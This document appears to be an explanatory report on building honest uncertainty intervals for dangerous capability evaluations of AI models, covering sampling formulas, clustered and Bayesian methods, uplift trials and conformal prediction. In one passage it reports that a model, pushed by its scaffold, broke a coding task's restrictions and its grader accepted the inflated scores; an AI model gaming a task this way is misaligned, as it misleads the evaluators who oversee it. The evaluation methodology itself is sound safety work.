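# Honest uncertainty intervals for dangerous capability evaluations

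## What an interval on a capability test promises

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or running AI research without human researchers. AI developers and outside evaluators run these tests before a model's release. The result is usually a number, and evaluators increasingly attach an uncertainty interval to it, such as 30% plus or minus 14 percentage points. The interval is honest if it contains the quantity it is meant to contain as often as the evaluator says it will. Part of this is textbook statistics. The harder part is that the interval could be meant to contain any of at least four different quantities, and an interval that is honest about one can be badly wrong about another.

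### From tasks to a threshold

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a dangerous capability as one that materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts the methods of testing for such capabilities by how directly they measure the harm. The least direct method, and the cheapest to run, compares a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. A more direct method tests one skill that experts think is holding attackers back, such as laboratory technique. The most direct has people work through a long stretch of a simulated attack, some with the model and some without, and measures the difference.

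In most of these tests, the evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, a grader marks each attempt, and the score is the share of tasks solved or the average mark. The score also depends on choices such as whether to count refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, against a human expert baseline of 21.6%. That 61% excludes every question the model refused, so it measures what the model knows when it answers, not what an ordinary user could get from it.

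A developer or regulator then compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. Developers often define these thresholds in words. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack, for example, specifies no percentage score. It covers a model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems with no human help. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached this level. By September it had decided that Astra had reached it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit-writing, and the company had built a new test set of 20 recent vulnerabilities in case the public ones had leaked into training data. Experts had also seen the model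 break a hardened browser and operating system.

Developers sometimes turn a threshold's wording into a pass mark. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic chose 45 software problems that would each take an engineer more than an hour and set the mark at a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials. The model solved 21 of the 45, or 46.7%, which Anthropic recorded as just below the mark. If the problems were a random sample from a larger set, the simplest textbook interval around 46.7% would run from about 32% to 61% at its widest, with the pass mark well inside it.

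Anthropic has since moved away from marks like that one. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's clearest evaluations have saturated, meaning that models solve so much of them that further gains no longer show. In July 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 against its AI research threshold partly by whether the model could substitute for the company's own researchers, and concluded that it was not close. Deciding whether a test score meets a threshold stated in words remains a matter of judgement, and an interval around the score doesn't measure the uncertainty in that judgement.

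Suppose a model solves 12 of the 40 tasks on a test, a score of 30%, and the developer has set the danger threshold at 50%. This example is invented and simpler than the real case, but close to it in size. The simplest formula gives a 95% interval from about 16% to 44%. Does that interval show that the model is safely below the threshold?

### Three kinds of interval

What an interval promises depends first on its type. A *confidence interval* is a range from a procedure whose ranges would contain a fixed unknown quantity at a stated rate, such as 95%, if the evaluator repeatedly drew new samples. The 95% describes the procedure. The range from 16% to 44% either contains the model's true success rate or doesn't, and nobody can tell which from the 40 results alone. Lakens's *Confidence Intervals*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, adds that the rate holds if all the assumptions behind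 the calculation hold, a condition people tend to drop.

A *credible interval* is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given a prior (what the analyst believed before the test), a statistical model and the data. If the analyst starts by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 12 successes out of 40 give a 95% credible interval of about 18% to 45.5%. This range is nearly the same as the confidence interval, but it means that the analyst assigns a 95% probability to the true rate being inside it. An analyst with a different prior would get a different range from the same 12 successes.

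A *prediction interval* is a range for a future observation, such as the score on the next test, rather than for a fixed average. It is usually wider than an interval for the average because the next score will also vary by chance.

All three have a *nominal level*, the coverage the evaluator claims, and an actual *coverage*, the share of intervals, over many uses of the method, that contain the quantity they were meant to contain. Coverage is hard to check because the true value is normally unknown. One way to check it is to simulate data from assumed true values. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the mathematics testing platform MathArena, treats estimated success probabilities for each question as correct, simulates 1,000 new evaluations on the same questions, and counts how often the intervals contain the true value implied by those probabilities. Another way is to hide existing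 results and predict them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this with published benchmark scores, and its 80% prediction intervals contained close to 80% of the hidden scores.

Width is a fair basis for choosing between methods only once their coverage holds. In the 40-task example, cutting the range in half, to 30% plus or minus 7 points, would appear to double the precision, but coverage would drop from 95% to about 67%. An interval labeled 95% would then miss about one time in three instead of one in twenty. An interval from 0% to 100% has perfect coverage but is useless, so width still matters. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) starts from intervals with guaranteed coverage, then compares their widths at the same nominal 95% and the same budget of runs. Its design had the smaller average width in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

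### Four things the interval could be about

Coverage of what, though? With 12 tasks solved out of 40, the evaluator might mean any of these:

1. a rerun of the same test: the same model on the same 40 tasks with the same software;
2. new tasks of the same kind: another 40 tasks written to the same recipe;
3. the same model under stronger elicitation, that is, with better prompts, tools, training or computing budget drawing out more of what it can do;
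4. a later outcome, such as the next model's score.

Each target brings in a source of error that the one above it lacks. On a rerun, only the model's own randomness can change the score. A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the second run might come out at 11 or 14. New tasks add sampling error, because the first 40 may have been easier than the next 40. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls success on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and success across all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*.

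*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on 100 software engineering tasks, with five attempts at each task. Intervals for a rerun ranged from ±0.4 to ±1.9 points. Intervals for a different but equally reasonable set of tasks were much wider, from ±3.3 to ±5.5 points. The top two models were Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.7%. Neither is a clear winner once the comparison allows for the choice of tasks, because the interval for the gap between them runs from −1.4 to +9.7 points, which includes zero. Their rerun intervals do not overlap, so a reader who saw only those would conclude that Claude Opus 5.5 was better.

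Stronger elicitation adds the difference between what the test got out of the model and what someone more skilled or better funded could get. For example, the 40-task evaluator might have used a clumsy scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions) when a better one would have solved 20 tasks. Neither the rerun interval nor the new-tasks interval covers that difference, because both assume the same scaffold. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* gives a rough idea of how large it can be. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5%, with a new-tasks interval of ±3.7 points, but scored 66.7% when only its best of five attempts on each task counted. A user who can recognise the best attempt, which is not always possible, gets those 20 points from the same model with no new training.

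An interval for a later outcome must also allow for change in the thing being measured. The next model will be trained differently, and its scores may rise on some tests and fall on others. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on virology but lower on molecular biology. It also scored lower, at 69.8% against 72.8%, on a test of evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. Predictions of unseen scores are correspondingly imprecise. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, an 80% interval for a hidden score had a median width of 32.3 points when five other models' scores on that benchmark were known, and 23.0 points when twenty were known. Those hidden scores already existed, and the scores of a model nobody has trained yet should be harder to predict.

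### Errors that shrink and errors that don't

More data cures some of these errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a huge unseen stock and splits the variance of the average score into two parts. With *n* tasks and *K* attempts at each,

variance of the score = (variance between tasks + run-to-run variance ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*.

More tasks shrink both parts of the variance, while more attempts per task shrink only the run-to-run part. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks, because the width is proportional to the square root of the variance. At a 30% score, 160 tasks would give about ±7 points, compared with ±14 for 40 tasks.

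*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the share of the variance that came from differences between tasks on a coding benchmark and got between 0.59 and 0.95, depending on the model. With shares like those, rerunning the same 40 tasks indefinitely would narrow an interval of ±14 points to ±11 at best and barely change it at worst.

These errors are random. They push the score up on some occasions and down on others, so they average out. A systematic error pushes the score the same way every time, so more runs make the estimate more precise without removing the error. The fresh vulnerabilities that OpenAI assembled guard against one such error, the inflated score of a model that has seen the answers in training. Anthropic found another in two versions of a task about speeding up code. Its scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to try harder, the model often responded by breaking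 the task's restrictions, and the grader failed to reject the results, so the scores were too high.

The choice of tasks can also be systematic. Miller's formula needs something like a random draw, but test authors mostly write the tasks they can think of and can grade. Gelman's *Problematic interpretations of confidence intervals* (2014) quotes the statistics textbook by Freedman, Pisani and Purves: "With samples of convenience, standard errors usually do not make sense."

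Extra data can even make matters worse. Suppose the model's real ability, properly elicited, is 45%, but the clumsy scaffold holds it to 30% on average. A 95% interval from 40 tasks is wide enough to include 45% a little under half the time, by luck. With 400 tasks, the interval looks far better because it shrinks to about ±4.5 points around 30%, but it almost never includes 45%.

### Why repeats miss more often than one time in twenty

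Suppose a test has no systematic error. Its tasks are drawn at random, and its 95% confidence interval covers the true average exactly 95% of the time. If a second team repeats the test with its own random draw of 40 tasks, how often will its score land inside the first team's interval?

A 95% interval around one test score contains the score from an independent repeat of the test only about 83% of the time. Each score misses the true average by an independent random amount, so the gap between them has twice the variance of either score, and its standard error (its typical random size) is √2 times as large. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors of a single score each way, which is only 1.96/√2, or about 1.39, standard errors of the gap. For a standard normal variable *Z*, P(|*Z*| < 1.96/√2) = 0.83.

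*Understanding Replication* (Cumming, 2006) puts the average chance that a 95% interval captures a repeat's score at 83.4%. It also reports a survey of authors in leading psychology, neuroscience and medical journals, most of whom appeared to expect 95%. The chance varies widely between intervals. The median interval captures about 90% of repeats, while the one in twenty that misses the true value captures fewer than half. The average also assumes a repeat of equal size, as Lakens (2016) notes. If the second team used 160 tasks, its own error would be smaller and the capture rate would rise to about 92%; with 10 tasks it would fall to about 62%. If it reran the original 40 tasks, the two scores would share the error from sampling those tasks and agree more often than 83% of the time.

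Suppose the second team solves 19 of its 40 tasks, or 47.5%. That is outside the first team's interval and close to the danger threshold. But two fair tests of the same model will differ by that much roughly one time in ten, so the result doesn't show that the first interval was dishonest or that the model improved. A 95% prediction interval for the repeat would have run from about 10% to 50%. It reaches the danger threshold because it also includes the noise in a second test of 40 tasks, so its extra width isn't evidence that the model is more capable than the first interval suggested.

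People who build these intervals fall into roughly four camps. The first uses sampling statistics, treating the tasks as a sample and putting an interval around an average. The second uses conformal prediction, which sets a range for the next case from the size of a method's errors on past cases. The third consists of forecasters who work with scoring rules. They give a range for any outcome that someone can later check, and they are penalized for both width and misses, which gives them a reason to report their real uncertainty. The fourth doubts that an interval is the right product when a test may have failed to draw out what a model can do, and instead offers a bound with the assumptions it rests on. The methods differ a great deal, but the camps disagree mainly about what the interval is supposed to cover, a question that comes before any of the mathematics.

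## Intervals from sampling error

An evaluator who has a model attack 40 practice networks mainly wants to know how it would do against other networks like them. The score is therefore an estimate from a sample, and statisticians have had good methods for judging the error in such estimates for a century.

Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, made the case for using those methods on language models in 2024. The quantity of interest is the model's average score over the whole unseen stock of tasks. When each task is simply passed or failed, the standard error of the observed success rate *p* on *n* tasks is

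√(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With 12 of 40 tasks solved, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or 7.2 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent results roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve, and 95% of the area under that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its middle. The 95% interval is therefore 30% plus or minus 14 points, or 16% to 44%.

A major advantage of this interval is that calculating it requires no opinion about the model. Anyone who knows the numbers 12 and 40 can recompute it, including people who distrust the developer. Most researchers still leave it out. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

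### Tasks that come in families

The formula assumes that the 40 results are independent, and test authors rarely write 40 unrelated tasks. Suppose they took eight pieces of software and wrote five tasks about each. A model that understands one of the programs will tend to solve all five of its tasks, and a model that doesn't will tend to fail all five, so the fifth result adds little to the first four. With *m* tasks per family and a correlation *r* between results in the same family, the effective sample size is

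*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

For eight families of five with a correlation of 0.5, that is 40 ÷ 3, or about 13 tasks. The score is still 30%, but the interval widens from ±14 to ±25 points and runs from 5% to 55%, so the evaluator can no longer claim the model is below the 50% danger threshold.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a social science tool that estimates this effect from the results themselves. For every pair of tasks in the same family, the analyst subtracts the average score from each result and multiplies the two differences. If both results are above average or both below, the product is positive and adds to the variance. The size of the correction is hard to guess in advance. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, which is like losing eight-ninths of the sample. It was 1.9 times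 as large on a maths test with the same 250 problems in ten languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test.

Eight families are also very few for estimating a standard error. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated a similar problem, in which each person in a study writes several of the texts that a model classifies. The intervals were accurate only after two corrections, one for the effective sample size and one for the number of independent groups (the degrees of freedom). For eight families, the second correction raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.36. The interval in the example then runs from about 0% to 60%.

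Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, look for unlabelled families by grouping prompts with similar embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent a text's meaning). On tests of resistance to adversarial prompts, their correction reduced the average error by 4% to 73%.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

Suppose an older model, already judged safe, solved 8 of the same 40 tasks. If the evaluator treats the two scores as separate samples, the gap of 10 points has an interval of about ±19, which is too wide to show which model is more capable. But a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Miller takes the difference on each task and puts the interval around the average difference, which removes the variation that the two models share. If the new model solved the same eight tasks and four more, the interval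 shrinks to ±9 points, or about +1 to +19.

That interval is not convincing evidence that the new model is more capable, even though it excludes zero. The models' results differ on only four tasks, and if the models were equally able, the same model would do better on all four one time in eight. The normal curve is a poor approximation when the comparison depends on so few results.

Miller advises using much larger tests. An evaluator needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point gap between two models 80% of the time, under assumptions that Miller calls fictional but reasonable. Under the same assumptions, 40 questions would reliably detect only a gap of about 15 points or more. That minimum rises to about 30 points if each result is a single noisy attempt, with as much run-to-run randomness as Miller assumes in another example.

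A thousand questions is realistic for a multiple-choice exam, but much less so for the long tasks that bear most directly on danger, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. *HiBayES*, a web article from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that solving just one such task often costs hundreds of dollars in computing charges. Small tests will therefore remain in use, and the normal formula works badly for them.

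### Few tasks, few successes

Suppose the model solves 2 of the 40 tasks. The normal interval runs from −2% to 12%, but a success rate can't be negative. If the model solves none, the interval is 0% plus or minus 0. These errors matter because developers hope to report low scores for dangerous capabilities. A model with a true success rate of 5% will fail all 40 tasks about 13% of the time, and each time the evaluator would report a success rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

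The cause is that the formula takes its standard error from the observed score, which may itself be far off. The Wilson interval, from 1927, avoids this. The analyst goes through every possible true rate, works out the standard error that rate would imply, and keeps the rate if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving for the two ends gives

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

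Anglin explains that the interval's midpoint is close to the score the evaluator would get after adding two invented successes and two invented failures. Here that is 14 out of 44, or 32% instead of 30%. The shift towards 50% is large for small tests and shrinks towards zero as tests get larger.

The exact interval, also called Clopper-Pearson, does not use the normal curve. Its upper end is the true rate at which a result as low as the observed one, or lower, would happen only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the true rate at which a result as high, or higher, would happen only 2.5% of the time. If the tasks are independent, the interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but this guarantee makes it somewhat wider.

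| Tasks solved | Normal | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 16% to 44% | 18% to 45% | 17% to 47% |
| 2 of 40 | −2% to 12% | 1% to 17% | 1% to 17% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 9% | 0% to 9% |

When a model has no successes, the lower bound is zero, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% chance of error in the upper bound. A model with true success rate *q* fails 40 independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *q*)⁴⁰. That probability falls to 5% when *q* is 7.2%, so 7.2% is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound. A quick approximation is 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of tasks. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 straight failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Even a 0.1% rate can matter, because an attacker who can easily make a thousand attempts would succeed about once on average.

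Families of related tasks are an even bigger problem when every result is a failure. The clustered standard error is then zero too, so the evaluator can't estimate from the data how closely the tasks are related and has to assume it. In the worst case, the model always passes or fails all five tasks in a family together. The test then amounts to eight independent results, and the upper bound rises from 7.2% to 31%.

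### How often the intervals miss

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulation. (CLT is the central limit theorem.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks) and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should.

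Bootstrap intervals also came out too narrow. To make one, an analyst resamples the test's results thousands of times and measures how much the average varies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, does this for its estimates of how long a task models can complete. If the model failed all 40 tasks, every resample consists of 40 failures, and the interval again has no width. Wilson intervals and Bayesian credible intervals that start from a flat prior came close to their nominal level at every test size.

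The simulation favours the Bayesian intervals because it drew success rates from the same prior that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with models that mostly do well or mostly do badly. The Bayesian intervals became somewhat less accurate but generally still did no worse than the normal ones. The averages also understate how poorly the normal interval performs when success rates are low. For a model with a true success rate of 5% on a test of 40 tasks, the normal interval's coverage is about 87%.

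Every method had more trouble with related tasks. Bowyer and colleagues simulated families of tasks, each with its own success rate scattered around the model's overall rate. On small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave intervals with 95% coverage. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the families reached 95% coverage at every test size. So Miller's correction is the right idea, but evaluators can rely on it only when a test has a fair number of families.

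In 2026, Anglin extended this work with samples of 10 to 250 and true rates from 50% to 95%, and again found the normal formula and the simple bootstrap the least accurate, with coverage sometimes far below 95%. Also in 2026, Arawjo simulated tests of fewer than 100 items, with graded as well as pass-or-fail scores, and built the results into evalstats, a free program that picks a method to suit the data. The program reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also found that one Bayesian method for paired results, designed for small tests, gets worse beyond about 125 items, so no single method is best at every size.

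Arawjo's sharpest warning is about intervals that ignore the grader's bias. Evaluators often have a second language model mark the answers, check it against a few human marks, and then compute intervals as if the model's marks were correct. Close agreement with humans doesn't prevent this error. For many of the usual measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Evaluators can correct for the bias by having people mark a random subset of the answers, estimating the grader's bias from it, and including both the correction and its uncertainty in the interval. In Arawjo's demonstration, people marked 25 of the 80 items.

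### Borrowing strength across tasks

A hierarchical model is the Bayesian way to account for task families. It treats the families' success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution along with the rates. Each family's estimate falls between its own score and the overall average, closer to the average when the family has few tasks or when families generally differ little. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose the model under test has an overall success rate of 30%, but solved four of the five tasks about one program and none of the five about another. Estimating the two rates separately gives 80% and 0%, each based on only five tasks. Ignoring the families gives 30% for both, which discards the information that the model did better on one program than the other. With the correlation of 0.5 used above, partial pooling gives about 72% and 5%.

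Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) built such a framework, *HiBayES*, at the UK AI Security Institute, with layers for repeated attempts, tasks, subject areas and models. They accept Miller's error bars as a starting point but object that his methods assume a normal distribution and need at least 20 to 30 results in each group, which expensive tests often don't produce. The layers can matter a lot even with plenty of data. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is roughly 65%, halfway between the two subjects, and its interval covers both scores, because two subjects that differ this much are little guide to how the model would score on a third.

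Luettgau and colleagues also question fixed thresholds, since a danger line at 25% would treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. They would have evaluators base decisions on probabilities instead. In the 40-task example, a flat prior and 12 successes give a probability of about 0.6% that the true rate is above 50%. If the evaluator allows for the eight families by treating the result as 4 successes in 13 tasks, the probability is about 9%. A regulator might well accept 0.6% and reject 9%, though the two figures differ only because of an assumption about how the tasks are related.

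In the HiBayES paper, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies wholly inside the other's. This rule deserves less trust because a very small test gives a very wide interval, and almost any other model's interval will fit inside it. An evaluator can therefore more easily declare a new model no more dangerous than the old one by testing it less.

Later papers support the general approach. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares four ways of building intervals and finds that those that ignore the layers can produce spurious differences between models. A bootstrap that resamples whole families avoids this, but its estimates shifted with the amount of data. Under the hierarchical model, estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.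 Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent pass-or-fail results would, especially when models act over many steps. A statistical model with an extra term for this variation fitted the data markedly better.

Keller and colleagues at NIST, the American standards agency, reached similar conclusions with a different statistical approach. They applied generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, to results from 22 models on three benchmarks. They concluded that the interval from the ordinary standard error is valid for generalized accuracy, which covers all similar questions, but too wide for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set.

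Suppose, as an extreme case, that the model solves the same 12 of 40 tasks on every run and fails the other 28. Its accuracy on the fixed test is then 30% with no uncertainty, but its accuracy on tasks of this kind in general could still be anywhere from 16% to 44%. It takes repeated runs to distinguish this model from one that has a 30% chance of solving each task.

Mixed models gave narrower intervals for the wider population than the simpler methods did, but required more assumptions about the data. They also show how much scores vary between questions and between attempts at the same question. Two sets of reasoning problems both had average scores of about 83%. On one, which involved reading small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any given question but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, which involved judging logical arguments, scores differed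 less between questions, but the models were less consistent on each one. An evaluator who can afford only one improvement should add more questions to the first set, but run more attempts per question on the second.

### When the sample is people

An uplift trial compares people working with an AI model to people working without one, and its sample size is the number of participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models.

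Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The headline result is "no significant difference", but with only nine successes among 153 people, the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to all five of the trial's tasks together. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps. This estimate is more informative, but it generalizes from only five tasks, and they chose the analysis after seeing the first result.

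Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift studies should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They say researchers should specify in advance the smallest uplift that would worry them, recruit enough people to detect it 95% of the time, and call a model safe only if the interval excludes it. Their example is a fivefold increase. By that standard the laboratory trial is reassuring, since its interval stops at 2.62. If a doubling would worry a regulator, the trial is inconclusive, and detecting a doubling from 6.6% with 95% probability would take more than 500 people in each group.

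A second study from the same month found a larger effect on a different kind of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Hong's interval ends at 2.62, so the two do not overlap. Zhang's participants solved problems at a computer, while Hong's had to make things work at a laboratory bench. Each interval can be honest for its own kind of task, but neither includes the difference between the two kinds, which is larger than the sampling error in either study.

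### Nobody drew the tasks at random

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned people to the two groups, so there is a physical reason to expect chance differences of the size their interval allows for. Writing 40 hacking tasks involves no such randomization. Miller acknowledges this and describes the population of questions as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". Critics of sampling intervals reply that a population that nobody can list and nobody drew from is no basis for a 95% claim about real threats.

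The objection is strong. Test authors leave out tasks that would be too dangerous to build, as well as those they can't grade. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that researchers must use harmless stand-ins for ethical reasons, and propose checking that performance on the stand-ins predicts performance on related tasks. They suggest requiring the prediction to explain more than a quarter of the variation, which could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained. Balancing a test by difficulty may not help much either, since NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard question writers thought questions were and how hard they were for models. Attackers also look for targets where the model works rather than picking them at random, so even a perfect estimate of its average success rate could understate the danger.

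Treating the 40 tasks as a sample is reasonable if the population is narrowed to tasks that the same team would write to the same recipe. The interval is then about right for another 40 tasks from that team, but it doesn't describe the uncertainty about real attacks.

Doubts about the tasks are a reason to widen the interval, not to omit it. Suppose performance on real targets typically differs from performance on test tasks by 10 points, in either direction. The two errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the standard error rises from 7.2 to about 12.3 points and the interval widens from ±14 to ±24. The 10 points are a guess, and another evaluator might choose 5 or 20, but the 7.2 is calculated from the data and doesn't shrink with any view about real threats. An evaluator may report a smaller standard error than 7.2 only if the claim is limited to the fixed set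 of 40 tasks.

Sampling error alone can therefore be enough to undermine a safety claim, but ruling it out isn't enough to establish one. If the 40 tasks come in eight families, the interval reaches 55%, and the developer can't say that the model is below the 50% threshold, however realistic the tasks are. If the 40 tasks are independent, even the exact interval stops at 47%. The developer has then shown that the low score is unlikely to be due to bad luck in the choice of tasks, but still has to address every other explanation.

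## Intervals from past errors: conformal prediction

Sampling formulas calculate an interval from what the evaluator knows about a test, such as how many tasks it has and how closely they are related. The interval leaves out any source of error that isn't in the formula. The alternative is to base the interval on how wrong similar predictions have been. If a forecaster predicted nine benchmark scores and missed one by 20 points, that miss already includes the effects of unusual tasks, poor scaffolds, mistaken assumptions and bad luck, so the evaluator doesn't have to work out how much each contributed.

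*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) shows that the usual methods can miss the error that comes from fitting a curve with the wrong shape. The paper fits curves that predict a model's loss (its error on held-back data) from its size and the amount of training. The bootstrap puts an interval on such a prediction by refitting the curve to each resample of the data. With enough data, even a curve with the wrong shape hardly changes between resamples, so the interval shrinks around a prediction that is still wrong.

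Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into an interval with guaranteed coverage. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it in the early 2000s. It gives a prediction interval, so it suits outcomes that somebody will eventually observe, such as the next model's score. It can't be applied directly to a model's true success rate across all possible tasks, because nobody observes that rate and so there is no record of errors in predicting it.

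### From nine misses to an interval

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Settle on a forecasting method, using one set of cases.
2. Apply it to *n* other cases with known outcomes, and record how far off each forecast was, ignoring the direction.
3. Sort these errors and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest. Here α is the acceptable miss rate (0.2 for an 80% interval), and the brackets mean rounding up.
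4. Add that error to the new forecast, and subtract it, to get the two ends of the interval.

The "split" is between the cases in the first step and those in the second. Forecasting methods usually make smaller errors on the cases they were fitted to than on new ones, so an interval based on those errors would be too narrow.

Suppose a developer has made nine forecasts of benchmark scores, which missed by 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 20 points. It now forecasts that its next model will score 55% on a test with a danger threshold of 50%. For an 80% interval, (9 + 1) × 0.8 is 8, so the developer takes the eighth smallest error, which is 12, and goes that far either side of the forecast, from 43% to 67%. For a 90% interval it takes the ninth smallest error, which is 20, and gets 35% to 75%. Both intervals include the threshold. If the forecast had been 30%, the 80% interval would have stopped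 at 42%, but the 90% interval would have just reached 50%.

This record is too short for a finite 95% interval. The formula gives 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but the record has no tenth error. The 95% interval is therefore infinitely wide, which for a test score means 0% to 100%. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 past errors, and a finite 99% interval requires at least 99.

Even with plenty of past errors, high coverage requires wide intervals. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* uses conformal intervals, and in one version they were 19.4 points wide at the 80% level, 27.4 at 90% and 36.4 at 95%. If the errors had followed a bell curve with the same 80% interval, the 95% interval would have been only about 30 points wide. Large misses were more common than a bell curve would suggest, which is a good reason to use the errors themselves instead of assuming a bell curve.

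### Why ranking the errors is enough

The guarantee comes from ranking the new forecast's error, which is not yet known, together with the nine old ones. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the old cases, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest. Whenever it is, it is no larger than the eighth smallest old error, and the outcome falls inside the interval. Ties can only raise the coverage.

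The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new case's error is ranked along with the *n* past errors. An analyst who forgot this would calculate 95% of nine, round up to nine, and report 35% to 75% as a 95% interval, though its coverage would be 90%.

The method doesn't require the errors to follow a particular distribution or the forecaster to be accurate. A bad forecaster has large past errors and so gets wide intervals. The intervals also aren't much too cautious. With *n* past errors and no ties, coverage exceeds the nominal level by less than 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), which is 10 percentage points for nine past errors and 1 percentage point for 99.

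The argument does require exchangeability, meaning that reordering the past and new cases would not change their joint probabilities. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that this is weaker than independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because each card changes the odds for the rest.

### An average over forecasts and records

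*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that the guaranteed coverage is an average over every set of past cases the forecaster might have had, together with the new case. A developer has only one set, and if those cases happened to be easy, all of its intervals will be too narrow until it collects more. This is a serious problem for short records. If the errors are independent and have no ties, an 80% interval based on nine past errors has about a one in five chance of a real coverage below 70%. Other sets of nine give coverage above 80%, which keeps the average at 80%. With 99 past errors, the real coverage would almost always be between 70% and 90%.

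The guarantee also averages over different kinds of forecast. Suppose half of a developer's forecasts are about multiple-choice knowledge tests and half are about long hacking tasks, which are harder to predict. The 80% intervals could contain 95% of the knowledge scores and 65% of the hacking scores and still meet the guarantee. A regulator who cares only about hacking would be relying on intervals that miss about a third of the time. *Design-based conformal prediction* cites a proof that no conformal method can generally guarantee the right coverage for each specific case.

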